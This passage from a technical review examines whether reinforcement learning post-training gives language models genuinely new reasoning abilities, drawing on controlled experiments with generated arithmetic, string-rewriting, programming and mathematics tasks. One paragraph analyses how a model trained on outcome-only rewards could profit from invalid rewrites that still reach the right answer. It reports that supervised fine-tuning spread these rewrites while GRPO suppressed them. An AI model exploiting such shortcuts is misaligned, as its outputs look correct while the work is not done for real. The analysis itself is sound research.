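Llama's pre-training data, which surely included nested function calls in computer code, remained outside Yuan and colleagues' control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems that a program generated. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the comparison of base and trained models.)

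Each problem starts as a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. The program counts the arithmetic operations and then turns the network into a story about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer match the network. This keeps lucky guesses, which make pass@k hard to interpret elsewhere, from being counted as correct.

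In the main experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then used GRPO to train the model on problems from one of four ranges and tested the resulting models with up to 128 attempts per problem. On problems of the length seen in pre-training, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model, raising its accuracy on a single attempt but never the share of problems solved within 128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pre-trained model solved only occasionally, did raise the share solved within 128 attempts, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the pre-trained model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points.

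Zhang and colleagues draw two conditions from this. Pre-training must have left room for improvement, and the practice problems must lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The second condition follows almost directly from how GRPO works, because it learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is more informative, because the model was never rewarded on problems of that length.

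A second experiment tested how much of a setting a model needs to have seen before a skill will transfer to it. The team pre-trained models on problems of all lengths in one story setting, added varying amounts of the simplest problems in another, and then used reinforcement learning on both. When the second setting made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1%, the skill did not transfer. At 1%, it transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

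If the share refers to tokens, one per cent is about 100 million of the 10 billion used in pre-training, and 10 million weren't enough. A larger model might need less, so the result supports the need for some prior exposure more strongly than it supports any particular threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also report that correct solutions to longer problems in the second setting had structures unlike those in the first, and they suggest that the model was creating new patterns of reasoning. But a correct solution has to match the network behind its problem, so the unfamiliar structures come at least partly from the test questions, and the model contributed the ability to follow them.

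These results come from rewarding only the outcome, but two further experiments added other training signals. One used part of the computing budget for mid-training, where the model imitated solutions with 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning. This beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the longest problems. The other added a process reward for correct steps, which raised single-attempt accuracy on those problems by 4 to 5 points. Both methods are useful to developers, but their gains cannot be credited to outcome rewards alone.

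### Conflicting results on combination

In other controlled experiments, reinforcement learning did not teach a model to combine skills unless its supervised training had already included some combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When supervised training had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts produced large gains. The same reinforcement learning produced no gains when supervised training had covered only single problems, although the model had every individual skill it needed. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

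The practice problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs and already got some of them right. In *Select and Improve*, practice began with three-part chains. A model that had never seen a chain may have failed nearly all of these, which would leave GRPO with almost nothing to reward. Repeating that experiment starting from two-part chains would test this.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, are more sceptical. They studied models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that write programs from a fixed set of operations, and report that supervised training installs the ability to combine operations if the examples can't be solved by a shortcut. A handful of such examples was enough, while ten times as many that allowed shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning then kept the ability but did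 not extend it to deeper combinations. This result conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues' gains on three and four functions, and the difference in practice problems may not explain the conflict. The tasks also differ, because Yuan and colleagues' prompts state which functions to apply, whereas a model that writes a program has to choose the operations itself.

### When every attempt fails

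If a model can learn from outcome rewards only when it sometimes succeeds, a model that never succeeds should learn nothing. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* using DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families by the kind of solution they need.

One set of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks. The player's factory can remove the mark at the front, add one at the end, and send the robot down different paths depending on the colour it finds. The team invented a programming language for such factories, so no model could have seen programs in it. In the family they studied most, a factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern. For example, if the pattern is red followed directly by blue and there are no other colours, one part of the factory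 removes marks until it finds red. A second part checks the next mark, accepting the robot if it is blue and moving on to the following mark if it is red.

The starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. With no success in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was very probably below one in 4,000. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress, as expected.

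The team then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but then progress stalled with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. From that point, the team switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

Sun, Cao and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for networks that generalise suddenly, long after memorising their training examples. But a sudden jump doesn't require a moment of insight, because a steady process can look like a long wait followed by a breakthrough. In the simplified calculation of how a useful habit spreads, a habit that starts in 0.1% of responses stays below 1% for about nine-tenths of the time it takes to reach 50%.

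The warm-up used partial credit, so outcome rewards alone did not produce this success. But training used no worked solutions and did not score the reasoning, since the test cases apply only to the finished program. A curriculum of easier families could replace the warm-up, but only if the families were well chosen. Practice on a related kind of pattern matching led to near-complete success, while equally hard practice on treating colours as binary digits did not. On a harder family, even partial credit never produced a program that passed every test.

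It is less clear how new the solution was. Sun, Cao and colleagues describe the strategies as unlike conventional programming, but they also compare the factories to finite-state automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and store only their current state. Textbooks explain how to build an automaton that finds a pattern. The model may have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language, which would still be a large change for a model that had failed 12,800 times.

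### Watching new steps appear

One experiment comes closer to showing a new procedure arise from outcome rewards alone. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules. For example, if "dff" can become "b", "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a", the model can reduce "dffae" to "bae", then to "bc", then to "a". In pre-training, every rewrite used exactly one rule.

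For reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter. It earned 1 if its steps were in the right format and the last letter was correct, and 0 otherwise. Its responses were limited to 256 tokens, which was just enough for the shortest solution that used one rule at a time on the easiest problems, but not on harder ones. With 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level, the pre-trained model solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 problems from the easiest level to the hardest. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after training on the first three levels, the model reliably solved the hard problems within 16 attempts.

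The model merged steps. Sometimes it applied two rules in sequence, going straight from "bae" to "a", and sometimes it applied two at once, going straight from "dffae" to "bc". Merged steps were rare for the first 5,000 training iterations. By about iteration 12,500, they had become more common than single-rule steps, and the model was mostly reusing merged steps it had found earlier.

Because the reward ignored the steps, the model could also have profited from invalid rewrites that happened to end in the right letter. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions led to many of these, whereas GRPO kept them rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this with the way GRPO treats failures. For any feature of a response, the push is proportional to

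$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Here $n$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, and the feature appears in $k^+$ of the correct ones and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, and an invalid rewrite appears in 2 of the correct ones and 9 of the 12 wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the correct rollouts trains the model to copy the rewrite from the two that contain it. GRPO makes the rewrite less likely, because it appears in 75% of the wrong rollouts but only 50% of the correct ones. With the advantages given earlier, the total push on the rewrite is 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.8.

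The same difference may explain why supervised training failed on Yuan and colleagues' functions. A solution that ignores one function still gets the right answer when that function leaves the string unchanged, and supervised training would teach the model to copy it. GRPO would also penalise ignoring the function whenever that gives a wrong answer.

This experiment is zero RL in the strict sense, and the researchers know that pre-training never demonstrated a merged step. The result depends heavily on the length limit, however. The pre-trained model might have solved the hard problems one rule at a time if it had been allowed to write more, so training may have given it a shorter method rather than an answer it could never have reached. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model produced valid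 merged solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. It also applied some of them to a pattern that training had never required.

### Harder versions, new combinations and new strategies

So far, "new" has meant different from the training problems in any of several ways. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these using 40 kinds of generated mathematics problem, with categories borrowed from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

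- A harder version needs the same method on a bigger case. A model might practise counting rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon and then face a twelve-sided figure.
- A new combination needs two methods that the model practised separately. After finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it might have to find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$.
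- A new strategy is needed when the practised method becomes hopeless. A model might learn to count five-letter words from a small stock of letters by listing cases. The test asks for words of length *n* from *n* − 1 copies each of three letters. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

Reinforcement learning on Qwen models brought clear gains on harder versions of the tasks, limited gains on new combinations of skills, and little or no gain on new strategies. A program generated the correct answers, and the practice for the combination tests covered only the separate skills. The limited gains on combinations agree with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single functions doesn't teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026)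 also reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

Another part of DELTA contains an exception. The same 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. Training used an all-or-nothing reward throughout, with no warm-up, because the model could already solve a few of the easiest problems. It practised each complication separately, yet afterwards it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two, up from almost none. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine, since a program can include one module for rotation and another for movement. The gains shrank as the problems got harder, and the model still scored near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising a perfectly repeating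 path.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, show that the shape of a combination matters as well as its length. They represented each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. The skill models gained from reinforcement learning carried over to larger sets of numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. But models mastered balanced shapes such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before lopsided ones, and stayed weak on those like *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)), where the nested operations are on the right. Perhaps this is because a model writes from left to right, so it must choose *a* before it has worked out the rest.

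### Whether a combination is something new

The best case for counting combinations as new strategies starts with computer programs, which can be new even though every program combines a small set of basic operations. Yuan and colleagues point to a psychological theory from 1982 in which people acquire skills by joining simpler ones and then practising the result until it becomes a unit. That fairly describes Abdulsalam and colleagues' merged steps. Knowing the parts also clearly wasn't enough, since a model that was right on 90% of single functions got almost nothing right when three were combined. What it learned from pairs also helped it in a different game.

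The strongest objection is that Yuan and colleagues' prompts spell out the combination. The model only has to carry out *f* and *g* in the stated order, not discover that *g* should follow *f*. It may have learned just the habit of finishing the inner step and passing the result on, which would explain the gains on combinations of three, four and five functions. This pattern is common in computer code. Mathematics problems don't come with such instructions, and choosing what to combine is usually the hard part. When *OMEGA* and *DELTA* tested for a change of approach, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing.

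Carrying out a given combination is thus a weaker achievement than finding one. Countdown, Manufactoria and the letter-rewriting task all require some searching for a combination, so the string functions aren't the only evidence of novelty. The line between a combination and a new strategy is also blurry. Counting all the words and subtracting the exceptions combines two familiar operations, but it seems new because a model trained to list cases is unlikely to put them together. This favours judging novelty by practical reach, as the definition of discovery does. By that standard, Yuan and colleagues' model made modest discoveries.

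### From invented tasks to mathematics and code

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their two conditions explain why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion on ordinary benchmarks, where pre-training had already covered the material. This explanation is incomplete, because Yue and colleagues' GRPO run seems to have met both conditions. Many of the training problems lay at the edge of the base model's ability, and the base model left nearly a third of the test problems unsolved, yet the share solved within 256 attempts fell after training. Something besides coverage and difficulty must matter, and one possible factor is that competition problems have less in common with each other than generated ones do. Practice on one zoo problem helps with the next because both use the same few operations, while the idea a model lacks for one olympiad problem may be of no use in another.

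A large model might have more to discover through reinforcement learning than a small model trained on a single kind of text, or it might have less. It has many more skills to combine, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on logic puzzles may help with mathematics for this reason. But it has probably seen many of the combinations already, which leaves less to discover. These experiments also mostly measured which problems a model could solve, not whether it stopped to check its work, so they bear on claim 5 much more than on reflection.

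Some evidence from more natural problems agrees with the results from the invented tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Because these are averages over eight attempts, the gains could reflect sharpening as easily as discovery.

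*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the methods a model used on ordinary programming problems before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 responses each time. On one problem, the base model used three methods, and the trained model used only one of them, binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Another problem was to find where one pattern occurs close to a second. The base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 responses, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16.

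A method missing from 16 samples could still appear in as many as 17% of responses, so the base model might have used it on the second problem if sampled a few more times. The model could already use the method, since half of its responses to the first problem did.
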